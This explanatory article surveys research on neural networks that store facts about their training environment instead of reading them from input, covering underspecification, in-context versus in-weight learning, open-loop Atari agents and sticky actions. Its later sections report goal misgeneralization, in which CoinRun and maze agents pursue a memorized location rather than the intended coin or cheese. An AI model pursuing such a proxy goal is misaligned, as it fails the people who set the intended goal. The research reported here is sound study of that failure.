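# Neural networks that memorize facts about their training environment instead of observing them

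## What it means to store a fact instead of reading it

A neural network computes its output from its current input, such as a camera image or a sentence, and from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay the same from one input to the next. Many facts about the world could come from either source. When a fact never changes during training, the network can store that fact in its weights and ignore the part of the input that shows it, which works well until the fact changes.

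Suppose engineers train a network to control a warehouse robot that lifts boxes onto a shelf. The robot's camera can see the shelf, which is one metre above the floor in every training run. The trained network lifts every box to one metre. Then someone raises the shelf to two metres. If the network works out the shelf's height from the image, the robot lifts the next box to two metres. If the network has only learned to lift to one metre, the robot still lifts the box to one metre and lets go, though the shelf is no longer there. Both kinds of network behave the same while the shelf is at one metre, so nobody could have told them apart by watching the robot before the shelf moved.

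A *policy* is the function that maps what an agent observes to what it does, and here that function is a neural network. An *observation* is the input the network receives at run time, such as an image, a sensor reading or a text. Both terms come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard formalism, in which the environment has a state, the agent receives an observation of that state, and the policy gives a probability for each possible action. The observation may leave out parts of the state. If it leaves out the height of the shelf, the height can only come from the weights. The cases of interest here are those where the observation does reveal the fact.

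A network *reads a fact* when it takes the fact from the current observation, so its output changes correctly when the fact changes. A *stored fact* is a fact about the training environment that the network's weights supply, so the output does not follow the observation when the fact changes. A network's performance in an environment where the fact never changes therefore can't show whether the network reads the fact or has stored it.

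### Why training cannot tell the two apart

Let C be the fact, X everything else in the observation, and c the value that C has in training. Let f(X, C) be a network that reads the fact and acts correctly whatever its value, and let g(X) = f(X, c) be a second network that takes no input from C. On every training example C equals c, so f and g give the same output and get the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. This is true for any loss function and any amount of data, as long as C stays at c. In statistical terms, the data do not identify which function is right.

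Testing on held-back data does not show whether a network has stored a fact or is reading it, because the test data usually comes from the same source as the training data. Much reinforcement learning research used no held-back data at all. Kirk and colleagues point out that work on popular benchmarks, such as the Atari video games and the simulated robots of MuJoCo, evaluates a policy on exactly the environment it trained in.

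The general name for this situation is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data. They trained sets of networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes things like the starting weights, and then gave them stress tests outside the ordinary test data. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, networks with matching scores on the ordinary test data performed differently on the stress tests.

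D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which a misleading feature raises accuracy on the training data, so the best-scoring predictor has to use it. With a constant, at least in the ideal case, the training loss is the same whether the network reads the value or stores it. Real cameras are imperfect, though. If the image gives the shelf's height with a little random error, a network that reads the height inherits that error, while one that stores it is exactly right every time and so has a slightly lower training loss.

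Variation in the environment has the opposite effect. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that if an agent chooses well under a large set of shifts in its environment, an approximate causal model of that environment can be reconstructed from its choices. A causal model is an account of which variables influence which, and how strongly. If the choices are optimal, the reconstruction is exact. An agent that meets no shifts need not have learned such a model. The theorem covers only single decisions that do not alter the environment, such as classifying an image, which leaves out most robots and game-playing agents. It also does not show that varied training will produce an agent that copes with shifts, only that any such agent must have learned the model.

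### A worked example with two adjustable numbers

When different solutions give the same loss, which one the network learns depends on the learning algorithm and on seemingly harmless details of the set-up. To see how, suppose the warehouse robot's network has only two adjustable numbers, v and b, and outputs v·C + b, where C is the shelf height measured by the camera. The weight v multiplies the measurement, and the bias b is added whatever the input. The correct output is C. A network that fully reads the height has v = 1 and b = 0, while one that fully stores it has v = 0 and b = c, where c is the shelf height throughout training. Every pair with vc + b = c gives zero error in training, and there are infinitely many such pairs.

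Gradient descent, the standard learning algorithm, moves each number in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. Let the loss be half the squared error, ½(vc + b − c)². Its derivative is (vc + b − c)·c with respect to v, and (vc + b − c) with respect to b. If both numbers start at zero and have the same learning rate, every step moves v exactly c times as far as b, so v = c·b throughout. Substituting this into vc + b = c gives the end point:

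v = c²/(1 + c²)  and  b = c/(1 + c²)

With the height in metres, c = 1 and both numbers end at 0.5, so half of the network's output comes from reading the shelf's height and half from the value it has stored. When the shelf moves to two metres, the output is 0.5 · 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the robot lifts the box halfway between the old shelf height and the new one.

If we measure the same shelf in decimetres, c = 10, and the formulas give v ≈ 0.99 and b ≈ 0.1. With the shelf at 20 decimetres, the output is about 19.9, which is nearly right. The shelf, the camera and the task are unchanged, but the larger input number gives v a larger share of each correction. That alone makes the network read almost all of a fact it had previously half stored.

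Engineers often centre their inputs by subtracting the training average. For an input that is always c, the average is also c, so the centred input is zero on every training example. The derivative with respect to v has the input as a factor, so it is also zero, and v keeps its initial value. The bias rises to c and stores the whole value, so the network still lifts to one metre when the shelf is at two.

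A little variation in the fact's value changes the solution, but training may take a long time to reach it. Suppose the shelf stands at 0.9 metres in half the training runs and at 1.1 in the other half, and the inputs are uncentred. Now only v = 1 and b = 0 gives zero error. But gradient descent first moves close to v = 0.5 and b = 0.5, where the error is already small. From there it reduces b and increases v about 400 times more slowly than it made the first correction. If training stops early, the bias still supplies much of the height. In what follows, *constant* therefore means a fact with the same *or nearly the same* value in all the training data.

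The rule behind the example holds for linear models in general. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) give the argument for losses such as squared error in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so gradient descent can change the weights only by adding combinations of those inputs. If it reaches zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss solution nearest its starting point. Other algorithms can reach different solutions. In one of the paper's examples, with a single training point and two weights, the zero-loss solution that a variant of mirror descent reaches depends on its momentum, which sets how much of each step carries over into the next.

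This argument shows how a constant can end up in the weights, but it doesn't prove that deep networks behave this way. There is some evidence that larger networks have a related tendency. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, studied the best output a network could give if it ignored its input. With squared error, this is the average of the correct answers. They proved that, in the tasks they analysed, deep linear networks (several layers with no non-linear steps between them) with bias terms learn this average first. They saw the same early phase in convolutional networks on image tasks and in people trained on a similar task over three days. The networks later stopped giving a constant answer because it was wrong for most examples. A constant answer causes no such errors when the fact never varies, so the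 network would presumably keep it.

A network can also return to the constant after training. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) fed trained networks inputs that were less and less like the training data. Across eight datasets, the outputs tended to drift towards the best constant answer. The internal signals that carried information about the input grew weaker in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the biases. Adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to cause mistakes, were among the exceptions. A network may therefore read a fact from inputs like those in its training data, but fall back on something like a stored average when inputs are very different.

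### Constants and lookups

The height of a shelf that always stands at one metre is a constant, and so is the position of a coin that never moves in a video game. A network can also store a fact that varies a lot, as long as something else in the observation indicates its value. If the company trains its robot in ten warehouses, each with a different shelf height and wall colour, the network could measure the shelf, or it could recognize one warehouse's green walls and recall that the shelf there stands at 1.4 metres. The second method is a *lookup*, which means recognizing a familiar input and recalling the fact that went with it in training.

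The identifiability argument applies here almost unchanged. Let Z be the identifying input, here the wall colour, and suppose C = h(Z) throughout training for some fixed function h. A network that computes its output from C and one that computes it from h(Z) agree on every training example. A true constant is the special case where h has the same value everywhere.

Constants and lookups fail differently. A network that stores a constant gives the same height everywhere, so it is wrong in every building whose shelf differs from the training shelf. A network that stores a lookup does well in all ten familiar warehouses, so it can appear to be measuring the shelf. But it goes wrong if someone raises the shelf in the green warehouse, and it has no entry for an eleventh warehouse. Varying the height from one warehouse to the next is enough to rule out a single stored value, but it only gives the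 lookup more entries. To rule out the lookup, the engineers have to vary the height *within* each warehouse, so that the walls no longer predict it.

### Memory and context in transformers

Researchers have studied the choice between lookup and reading most closely in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their term for reading is *in-context learning*, which means using information in the current input to solve a task without changing the weights. Their term for lookup is *in-weight learning*, the ordinary kind, in which repeated training examples leave associations in the weights. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, picture in-weight learning as a simple lookup table.

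Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built a task that a network can solve in two ways. Each training sequence shows eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, then one more character for the network to label. Three of the eight labelled images show the same character class as the last one, so the network can find a match and copy its label. Each class also keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can memorize the pairing and ignore the eight examples.

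Two tests show which method the network uses. In the first, the experimenters relabel the characters 0 or 1 at random in each sequence, so the network can learn the right label only from the examples in view, and guessing scores 50 percent. In the second, they keep the training labels but leave the character's class out of the examples, so the network can get the label only from memory.

Accuracy on the relabelled sequences rose and then fell, while accuracy on the memory test slowly increased. Training loss kept falling throughout, so the switch wasn't visible in the loss curve. Earlier work with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, whereas most of these runs lasted 50 million. Deeper networks showed the same decline. Using more character classes, which made each one appear less often, slowed the decline. L2 regularization, a penalty on large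 weights, seemed to prevent it for as long as the experiments ran.

It is surprising that the network comes to rely on memorized labels, since the examples in its context always contain the answer. Singh and colleagues suggest that a new image never matches the examples perfectly, which leaves a small error that memorized labels can remove, as in the noisy camera example. Russin and colleagues describe an effect in the opposite direction. When a network succeeds from context, it makes few errors, so its weights change little. In the character task, this seems to delay memorization without preventing it.

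Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, offer a theory of when each method should prevail. Their simplified model contains a memorizing predictor and a context-based predictor, and for each input it uses whichever has the lower expected error. The memorizing predictor improves with each example of the same item. The context-based predictor works from the start, but irrelevant examples in the context keep its error from falling below a certain level. The model therefore uses context for rare items and memory for common ones, and with enough training it sees even rare items often enough to rely on memory. The theory does not fully explain cases where both methods could do equally well, and Chan and colleagues found some in which in-context learning persisted. They also fine-tuned a real language model, Gemini Nano, to memorize certain data,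 and its ability to learn from context declined.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) later showed that the switch to memory is only partial. The experiment used a smaller transformer and only two labelled examples per sequence. One test swaps the labels of the two examples. If characters X and Y had labels 24 and 25 in training, the sequence now shows X with 25 and Y with 24. The score is 1 if the network follows the swapped labels and 0 if it uses the pairings from training. The score was high early in training and ended at 0. Yet the same network did barely better than chance when the correct label was missing from the sequence. Its weights stored which label belongs to which character, but it could produce that label only by copying it from somewhere in the input. When the matching example was identical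 to the query image, in-context learning lasted. This fits the idea that in-context learning fades because the example and the query match imperfectly.

A similar drift occurs in models trained on ordinary language. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) examined checkpoints saved during the training of MultiBERTs, a family of mid-sized language models, to see whether the models' internal activity marks a word as a noun or an adjective. Either the word itself or its position in the sentence can indicate this, and in "The happy is dog" the two conflict. As training went on, the models relied increasingly on the word itself. When the researchers replaced the words with random, meaningless tokens, so that only position could help, accuracy rose early in training and later dropped to chance.

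Architecture also affects how much a network relies on its context rather than its weights. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the character task with two unusual designs. One runs the same block of layers several times, and the other starts shallow and gains depth by duplicating its layers during training. Both kept more in-context learning and stored less in their weights than a conventional network of the same final depth, though in-context learning still declined over time.

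Most of these results come from small networks and artificial tasks. Large language models recall stored facts and use context at the same time, as Singh and colleagues acknowledged in 2023, and nobody has shown that longer training erases their use of context. The experiments do show that a network can shift from reading the answer in its input to recalling it from its weights while its training loss improves, even when every example contains the answer.

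### Irrelevant cues that are in view

A network can also go wrong by fitting its behaviour to features of the observation that are irrelevant to how the environment works. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem observational overfitting. The paper's opening example is the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, in which the agent earns reward for moving to the right. Maps of the image regions that most affected the agent's output highlighted the timer, clouds and background textures. All of these change as the character advances, so they correlate with progress in the training levels.

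The timer alone was enough for training, since an agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the target reward of 5,000. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

Changing one thing at a time can distinguish reliance on an irrelevant cue from reliance on a stored fact. A network that relies on an irrelevant cue wrongly changes its output when the cue changes, while a network that has stored a fact fails to change its output when the fact changes. One network can have both faults, and either can lead to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal. Looking up a stored fact also requires a cue, as the robot needs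 the green walls. The agent that saw only the scoreboard is a similar case, since the timer showed how far the run had got and the weights had to supply everything about the level.

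## Atari agents that play fixed sequences of moves

The Atari 2600, a home video game console of the 1970s, had no source of randomness, as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out. Early versions of the Arcade Learning Environment, the software that researchers use to train agents on Atari 2600 games, had none either. Each game starts in the same state, and in almost all of them the same moves always lead to the same outcome. Replaying every joystick movement from a good playthrough therefore gives the same score, even with the screen switched off.

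A fixed sequence of moves is an *open-loop policy*, which means that its actions depend on elapsed time or internal memory and not on observations. When a game is deterministic and always starts in the same state, the moves made so far determine its current state. An agent that always responds to the same situation in the same way therefore makes the same moves in every game, even if it chooses each one by looking at the screen. Someone who sees only the moves and the score can't tell whether the agent used the screen to choose them.

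### The Brute

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* describes the Brute, a program that several of its authors wrote to exploit the determinism of Atari games. The Brute stores the move sequences it has tried in a tree, along with the reward each one earned, and does not use a neural network. Because the game is deterministic, trying a sequence once shows exactly how much reward it earns. The Brute replays the best sequence so far, occasionally making a random move to look for a higher score.

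Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that estimates from the screen how much future reward each move will bring. After 50 million frames of play, the Brute averaged 6,909 points in *Asterix* to DQN's 3,501, and 1,432 in *Space Invaders* to DQN's 673. The Brute did worse than DQN in the other three games. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, it scored 1.1 to DQN's 32.2. In an earlier comparison with a different protocol, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

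### Turning a network into a finite-state machine

The Brute memorizes by design. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) studies whether trained recurrent networks do something similar. These networks pass a list of numbers from each step to the next as a memory. They could play open-loop, without responding to the screen, by using this memory to count steps.

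The memory can take infinitely many values, which makes it hard to interpret, so Koul and colleagues converted each network into a Moore machine. A Moore machine is a finite set of states, each with one move attached, plus a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and observation symbol. They let the trained network play and recorded its memory and its internal summary of the screen at each step. They then trained two autoencoders, small networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, one for the memory and one for the screen summary. Each number in the compressed version had to be −1, 0 or 1, so there were only finitely many possible codes.

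They then inserted both autoencoders into the original network, so that all information about the past and the screen had to pass through the codes. If this hurt the score, they trained the combined network to imitate the original. Finally, they let it play again, recorded which code followed which, and merged equivalent states. On three artificial tasks with known answers, this procedure recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 runs. In one task, the observations were useless and the agent had to count steps, so the machine had only one observation symbol.

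The machines for *Bowling* and *Freeway* also had a single observation symbol, so every frame reached them as the same input. The *Freeway* machine had one state, pressed Up at every step, and scored 21. The *Bowling* machine played an opening sequence, then repeated a loop of moves, and scored 60. Both played as well as the original networks without any retraining, which is strong evidence that the networks were not using the screen.

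In *Pong*, by contrast, the machine chose each move from the current screen and needed no memory. In *Breakout*, the original network scored 773, but its machines scored at most 423. The player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, and the codes had not captured this rare moment.

### Removing the decisions

Merging states makes a machine smaller, but it can put unrelated moments of a game into one state. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2021), Danesh, Koul and colleagues therefore kept the unmerged machines and looked for *decision points*, the states from which the next state depends on the observation. From any other state, the machine moves to the same next state whatever is on the screen.

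They then used a procedure they call functional pruning to test whether the decisions mattered. At each decision point, they removed the least-used branch, sent the machine down the most-used one instead, and ran the game again. If the score fell by more than a set tolerance, they restored the branch. Otherwise they left it out and tried the next. A machine that loses all its decision points this way plays a fixed sequence of moves.

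The table gives results for two machines per task, one with shorter codes and one with longer codes. Where it lists a single score, both machines got that score.

| Task | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bowling* | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 | 60 | 60 |
| *Boxing* | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 100 | 100 |
| *Breakout* | 4 and 5 | 0 and 0 | 404 | 404 |
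| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 43 and 34 | 0 and 0 | 3,060 | 3,060 and 3,080 |
| *Pong* | 0 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 21 | 21 |
| *Seaquest* | 46 and 18 | 0 and 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| *Space Invaders* | 102 and 35 | 0 and 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 6 and 7 | 2 and 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 9 and 79 | 2 and 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 and −79.9 |
| Lunar Lander | 195 and 249 | 184 and 230 | 180.4 and 204.9 | 172.2 and 197.3 |

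None of the seven Atari games needed a decision that depended on the screen. The last three tasks are standard control problems with some randomness, and the same procedure left decisions in place for them. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart from a random starting position, two decisions remained. One was to switch from pushing left to pushing right once the pole's velocity passed a threshold.

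Most of the Atari machines did respond to the screen before pruning. The two *Ms. Pac-Man* machines had 43 and 34 decision points, yet removing all of them didn't lower the score, and in one case raised it by 20 points. A *Pong* machine shows how this can happen. Once per round, it chose between three loops of moves based on tiny differences in the ball's position. The ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the network had learned a different loop for each. Either loop won the point, so Danesh and colleagues could delete the choice. They compare it to a driver who has two equally good routes to a shop and picks one by whether the temperature is odd or even. A map of the pixels that influenced the network would highlight the ball, though the choice made no difference to the score.

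Agents trained with R2D2, a stronger learning algorithm, gave the same result. Their *Breakout* machines scored 758 before pruning and 763 after, and the pruned machines again had no decision points.

These results show that the screen was unnecessary, but they don't show that the networks ignored it. The scores compare each machine with its pruned version, not with the original network, which the machine only approximates. The games were also deterministic, so some fixed list of moves would match any agent's play. Danesh and colleagues accept this, but reply that a network need not have learned such a list and that most of the unpruned machines branched.

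The machine's table also contains only transitions that occurred during play. One *Boxing* machine has 1,274 states and 1,270 observation symbols, so nearly every moment has its own state and its own symbol. The table is close to a transcript of one game and can't show what the network would have done if the screen had been different. The two studies also give opposite accounts of *Pong*. Koul and colleagues' machine relies on the screen without using memory, while Danesh and colleagues' pruned machine needs only memory, and both score 21. Both accounts fit because in a game that always unfolds the same way, the screen and the clock give the same information. The single-symbol machines for *Bowling* and *Freeway* are better evidence of networks that did not use the screen.

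Danesh and colleagues also tried Atari games with randomness, but the state machines became too large to analyse, and separate playthroughs passed through mostly different states. They suggest that their method may be inadequate for these games. Alternatively, the networks may store many sequences of moves and follow whichever best matches the current screen, which would be a form of lookup.

### Sticky actions

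Researchers responded to the Brute by making the games less predictable. Machado and colleagues proposed *sticky actions*, now a common setting, in which the emulator has a 25 percent chance at each frame of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Each change of action in a memorized list then has a 75 percent chance of happening on time, and after the first delay the remaining actions no longer match the state of the game. The chance that 20 changes all happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent.

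With sticky actions, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in *Asterix* and from 1,432 to 148 in *Space Invaders*. DQN's average went from 3,501 to 3,123 in *Asterix* and from 673 to 687 in *Space Invaders*. Each agent was scored under the conditions it trained in. The results therefore show that DQN can learn to play about as well when it can't rely on a fixed sequence, but not what a DQN trained without sticky actions relies on.

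In an older experiment, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, Hausknecht and Stone tested networks produced by simulated evolution. Networks that had evolved in deterministic games lost much of their performance when the games became slightly random. Those that had evolved with some randomness did worse in the deterministic games but held up better in the random ones.

Randomizing only the start of the game is less effective. A common method begins the game with a random number of idle steps, up to 30. This gives at most 31 openings, and an agent could memorize a sequence of moves for each. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well with these random starts, and that the idle steps have no effect in *Freeway*.

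In the games that *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) plotted, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and of Rainbow, an improved version of it, though Rainbow still scored higher than DQN. Sticky actions also fail to rule out the simplest open-loop policy. An agent that presses Up at every step of *Freeway* is unaffected, because the repeated action is the one it would have taken anyway.

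### When training without noise helps

An agent that will face noise later can sometimes do better if it trains without it. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) built 60 variants of *Pac-Man*, *Pong* and *Breakout* on small grids, many with noise that gave the pieces a small chance of moving in ways the rules normally forbid. They tested two groups of agents in the noisy games, one trained with the noise and one trained without it. In many of the variants, the group trained without noise scored higher, much as a tennis player might learn the strokes better indoors, away from the wind. Training in the noisy game worked better mainly when the two groups had explored different situations during training.

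The experiments gave the agents little opportunity to memorize, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the case for sticky actions. Even in the noise-free *Pac-Man* the ghosts moved at random, so a fixed sequence of moves would already have failed in training. Most of the agents were also tables with a separate entry for each arrangement of the board. Such an agent needs the ghosts' positions to find the right entry, whereas a neural network can learn to ignore them. The result suggests that noise can make a task harder to learn, and that this harm may outweigh the benefit when the game is already unpredictable. It doesn't show that agents can do without noise in a deterministic game.

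### Games with one thing changed

Sticky actions make the timing of moves unpredictable, but the maze in *Ms. Pac-Man* has the same walls in every game, and the shields in *Space Invaders* start in the same place. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested what agents do when such facts change by overwriting values in the console's memory. The agents had trained on the original games with sticky actions at 25 percent, usually for 200 million frames. The table gives typical scores before and after some of the changes for agents trained with the DQN, PPO and IMPALA algorithms.

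| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 to −15 | 18 to −15 | 9 to 6 |
| *Freeway*: all cars stopped | 27 to 0 | 31 to 8 | 33 to 35 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*: different maze | 4,232 to 602 | 7,225 to 357 | 3,652 to 631 |
| *Space Invaders*: shields three pixels to the right | 4,173 to 475 | 1,406 to 1,158 | 11,514 to 8,252 |
| *Bowling*: player shifted | 34 to 36 | 67 to 63 | 45 to 39 |

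Most of these changes should make the game easier or leave its difficulty about the same. To check this, the researchers had about 130 people each practise one game and then play an altered version. People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on *Bank Heist* and clearly worse on the new *Ms. Pac-Man* maze, though they lost less there than the agents did. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

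An agent's score can fall for reasons other than having memorized a fact. In *Pong*, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and earlier work by some of the same researchers found that agents use the paddle to judge where the ball is, so they miss when the opponent stands still. These agents do observe the screen, but they rely on the wrong part of it, like the *Sonic* agent that relied on the timer. Unfamiliar images can also disrupt a network even when the rules and layout stay the same. In *Boxing*, colouring the player red reduced PPO's score from 99 to −1.

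The *Space Invaders* result is more consistent with a stored fact. Shifting the shields by three pixels barely alters the picture, yet DQN lost almost nine tenths of its score, as it might if it had learned where to take cover and no longer checked where the shields were. PPO lost much less, and the margins of error for its scores with and without the shift overlap. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that received a simplified form of the objects on the screen, in some cases a list of positions, instead of the raw image. Recolouring hardly affected these agents, but most changes to the gameplay still lowered their scores a great deal, so unfamiliar pixels can't be the whole explanation. Identifying a stored maze or shield position with confidence would require examining the agent's moves, for instance to see whether it keeps steering towards corridors that are no longer there.

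Overwriting the console's memory can't change things that aren't stored there, such as the ladders in *Kangaroo*. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) got around this in *JAXtari* by rewriting more than 45 of the games from scratch, so that a researcher can move the ladders with a few lines of code. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the unmodified games and tested them on altered versions. The agents did worse on most of the changes, including some that made the game simpler. The rewritten games are close but not exact copies, and Delfosse and colleagues warn that some changes alter the best strategy, which makes the scores hard to compare.

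The same software can vary these facts during training, which is called *randomization*. For instance, it can put the ladders in a different place in each game, so that no single stored position works. Randomization is fast enough to be practical, since an agent can train on 100 million steps of a rewritten game in less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

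## Game agents trained with the goal always in one place

Memorizing a list of moves doesn't help an agent in a game whose layout changes every time, because the agent has to look at the screen to find the gaps and enemies ahead. But the agent can still memorize any fact that is the same in every layout, such as where the reward is. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on games with varying layouts that always had the reward in the same place.

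### A coin at the end of every level

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps with PPO, one of the algorithms behind the Atari agents. The network chose each move from the current image alone. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

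They then put the coin in random places the agents could reach. The agents avoided obstacles as well as before, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This became a standard example of goal misgeneralization.

The obstacles varied across the 100,000 levels, so the network had to learn to locate them from the image. The coin was always in the same place, so the network could reach it without learning to locate it.

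Several memorized facts could make the agent run to the right. It might have learned to move right, or to go to the wall that had always stood behind the coin. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. It was therefore following a direction, not heading for the wall.

PPO also trains a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides how the agent learns its moves. In the permeable-wall levels, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. In a separate comparison of 950 images, the estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The critic had learned something like a lookup from the sight of the wall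 to the reward that used to be there. The critic and the output that chooses moves had therefore stored different facts from the same training, although they share most of their image-processing layers.

### Does the agent see the coin at all?

An agent that runs to the right will collect some coins by accident because they are in its way. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Their trained agents missed it less often, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. This suggests that the agents did not ignore the coin completely. A weak attraction to it would make sense, since moving towards the coin and moving right earned the same reward in training.

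A replication by a DeepMind team found no such attraction. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained ten agents with a different algorithm and a different network, one that had a memory. The agents trained with a fixed coin earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so the team concluded that these agents hit coins only by accident. Either the algorithm or the network could explain why the two studies disagree.

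Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested another agent trained with the coin always in one place. On 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, it collected 59.13 percent of them. Their baseline was a simple script, rather than an invisible coin. The script moved right, jumped at random times, and collected 55.50 percent. With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be luck in the choice of levels. But it doesn't show that the agent saw the coins, because the agent was better than the script at avoiding monsters and lava and so would have survived to run into more coins. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while a coin was visible behind it.

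In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert when it was uncertain which move to make. The agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. It rarely asked when it reached a coin in the middle of a level, though it had never seen one there in training.

Trinh and colleagues then trained two helpers to decide when the expert should take over. One received the game image, and the other received only the activity of the agent's second-to-last layer. The first switched to the expert 11.4 percent of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The second switched 6.1 percent of the time with a coin and 13.4 percent without one. It tended to switch near ledges, where coins often were, and its decisions did not seem to depend on the coin.

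The agent's later layers therefore seem to have contained little or no usable information about the coin. The evidence isn't conclusive, because earlier layers may have registered the coin, and a helper can fail to learn from information that is there. But the finding fits Shah and colleagues' result better than a strong attraction to the coin would.

### How much the goal has to move

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and higher percentages helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every training level, but only within the rightmost 20 percent of the level. Running to the end no longer guaranteed the reward, so the network learned to use the coin's position, and the agents collected coins placed anywhere in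 the level, even where no training coin had been.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a maze game in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese and each level is a new maze. When they always put the cheese in the top-right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained more mice with the cheese in a random square within a region at the top right, increasing the region's size from 1 to 16. Performance on mazes with the cheese anywhere improved as the region grew, but the mice still relied on the location until the region was quite large.

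*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) later studied fifteen of these networks. During training, the cheese was always placed within a square region, which ranged from one to fifteen squares on a side across the networks. Networks trained with regions one or two squares wide never went after cheese outside the top-right five-by-five area, while those trained with larger regions sometimes did.

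The 2 percent that was enough in CoinRun does not apply to every environment. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built a simpler maze in which the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. With ordinary training on randomly generated levels, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10 percent of those levels. In a second maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the mouse could learn to go to the dish instead, separating the two in 1 percent of levels was enough.

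Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why a few exceptions may not be enough. Suppose a level's reward is at most 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in all the other levels and loses at most 1 in each of the exceptions. Its average reward is therefore at most α below the best possible average:

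average reward of the corner policy ≥ best possible average − α

If the cheese is moved in 1 percent of levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 reward on average. Real training stops a little short of the optimum, and if it can stop 0.01 short, it can end with this policy. The argument shows only that this outcome is possible.

An alternative is to concentrate training on levels where the agent has high *regret*, which is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. A mouse that goes to an empty corner has high regret in that level, so this method will show it more levels of that kind.

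When the agent can see the whole level, some policy does as well as possible in every level, so its regret is zero everywhere. If this method finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, that policy's average regret is at most ε over any mix of levels, including one in which the cheese is never in the corner.

In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried succeeded when the cheese was moved out of the corner in 1 percent of levels, and some succeeded with an even smaller share. One method stores levels and replays those with high estimated regret, so it can't replay a level with moved cheese if it has never been given one. Another method makes small random edits to its stored levels. When those edits could move the cheese, the method succeeded even if the cheese was in the corner in every level it started with.

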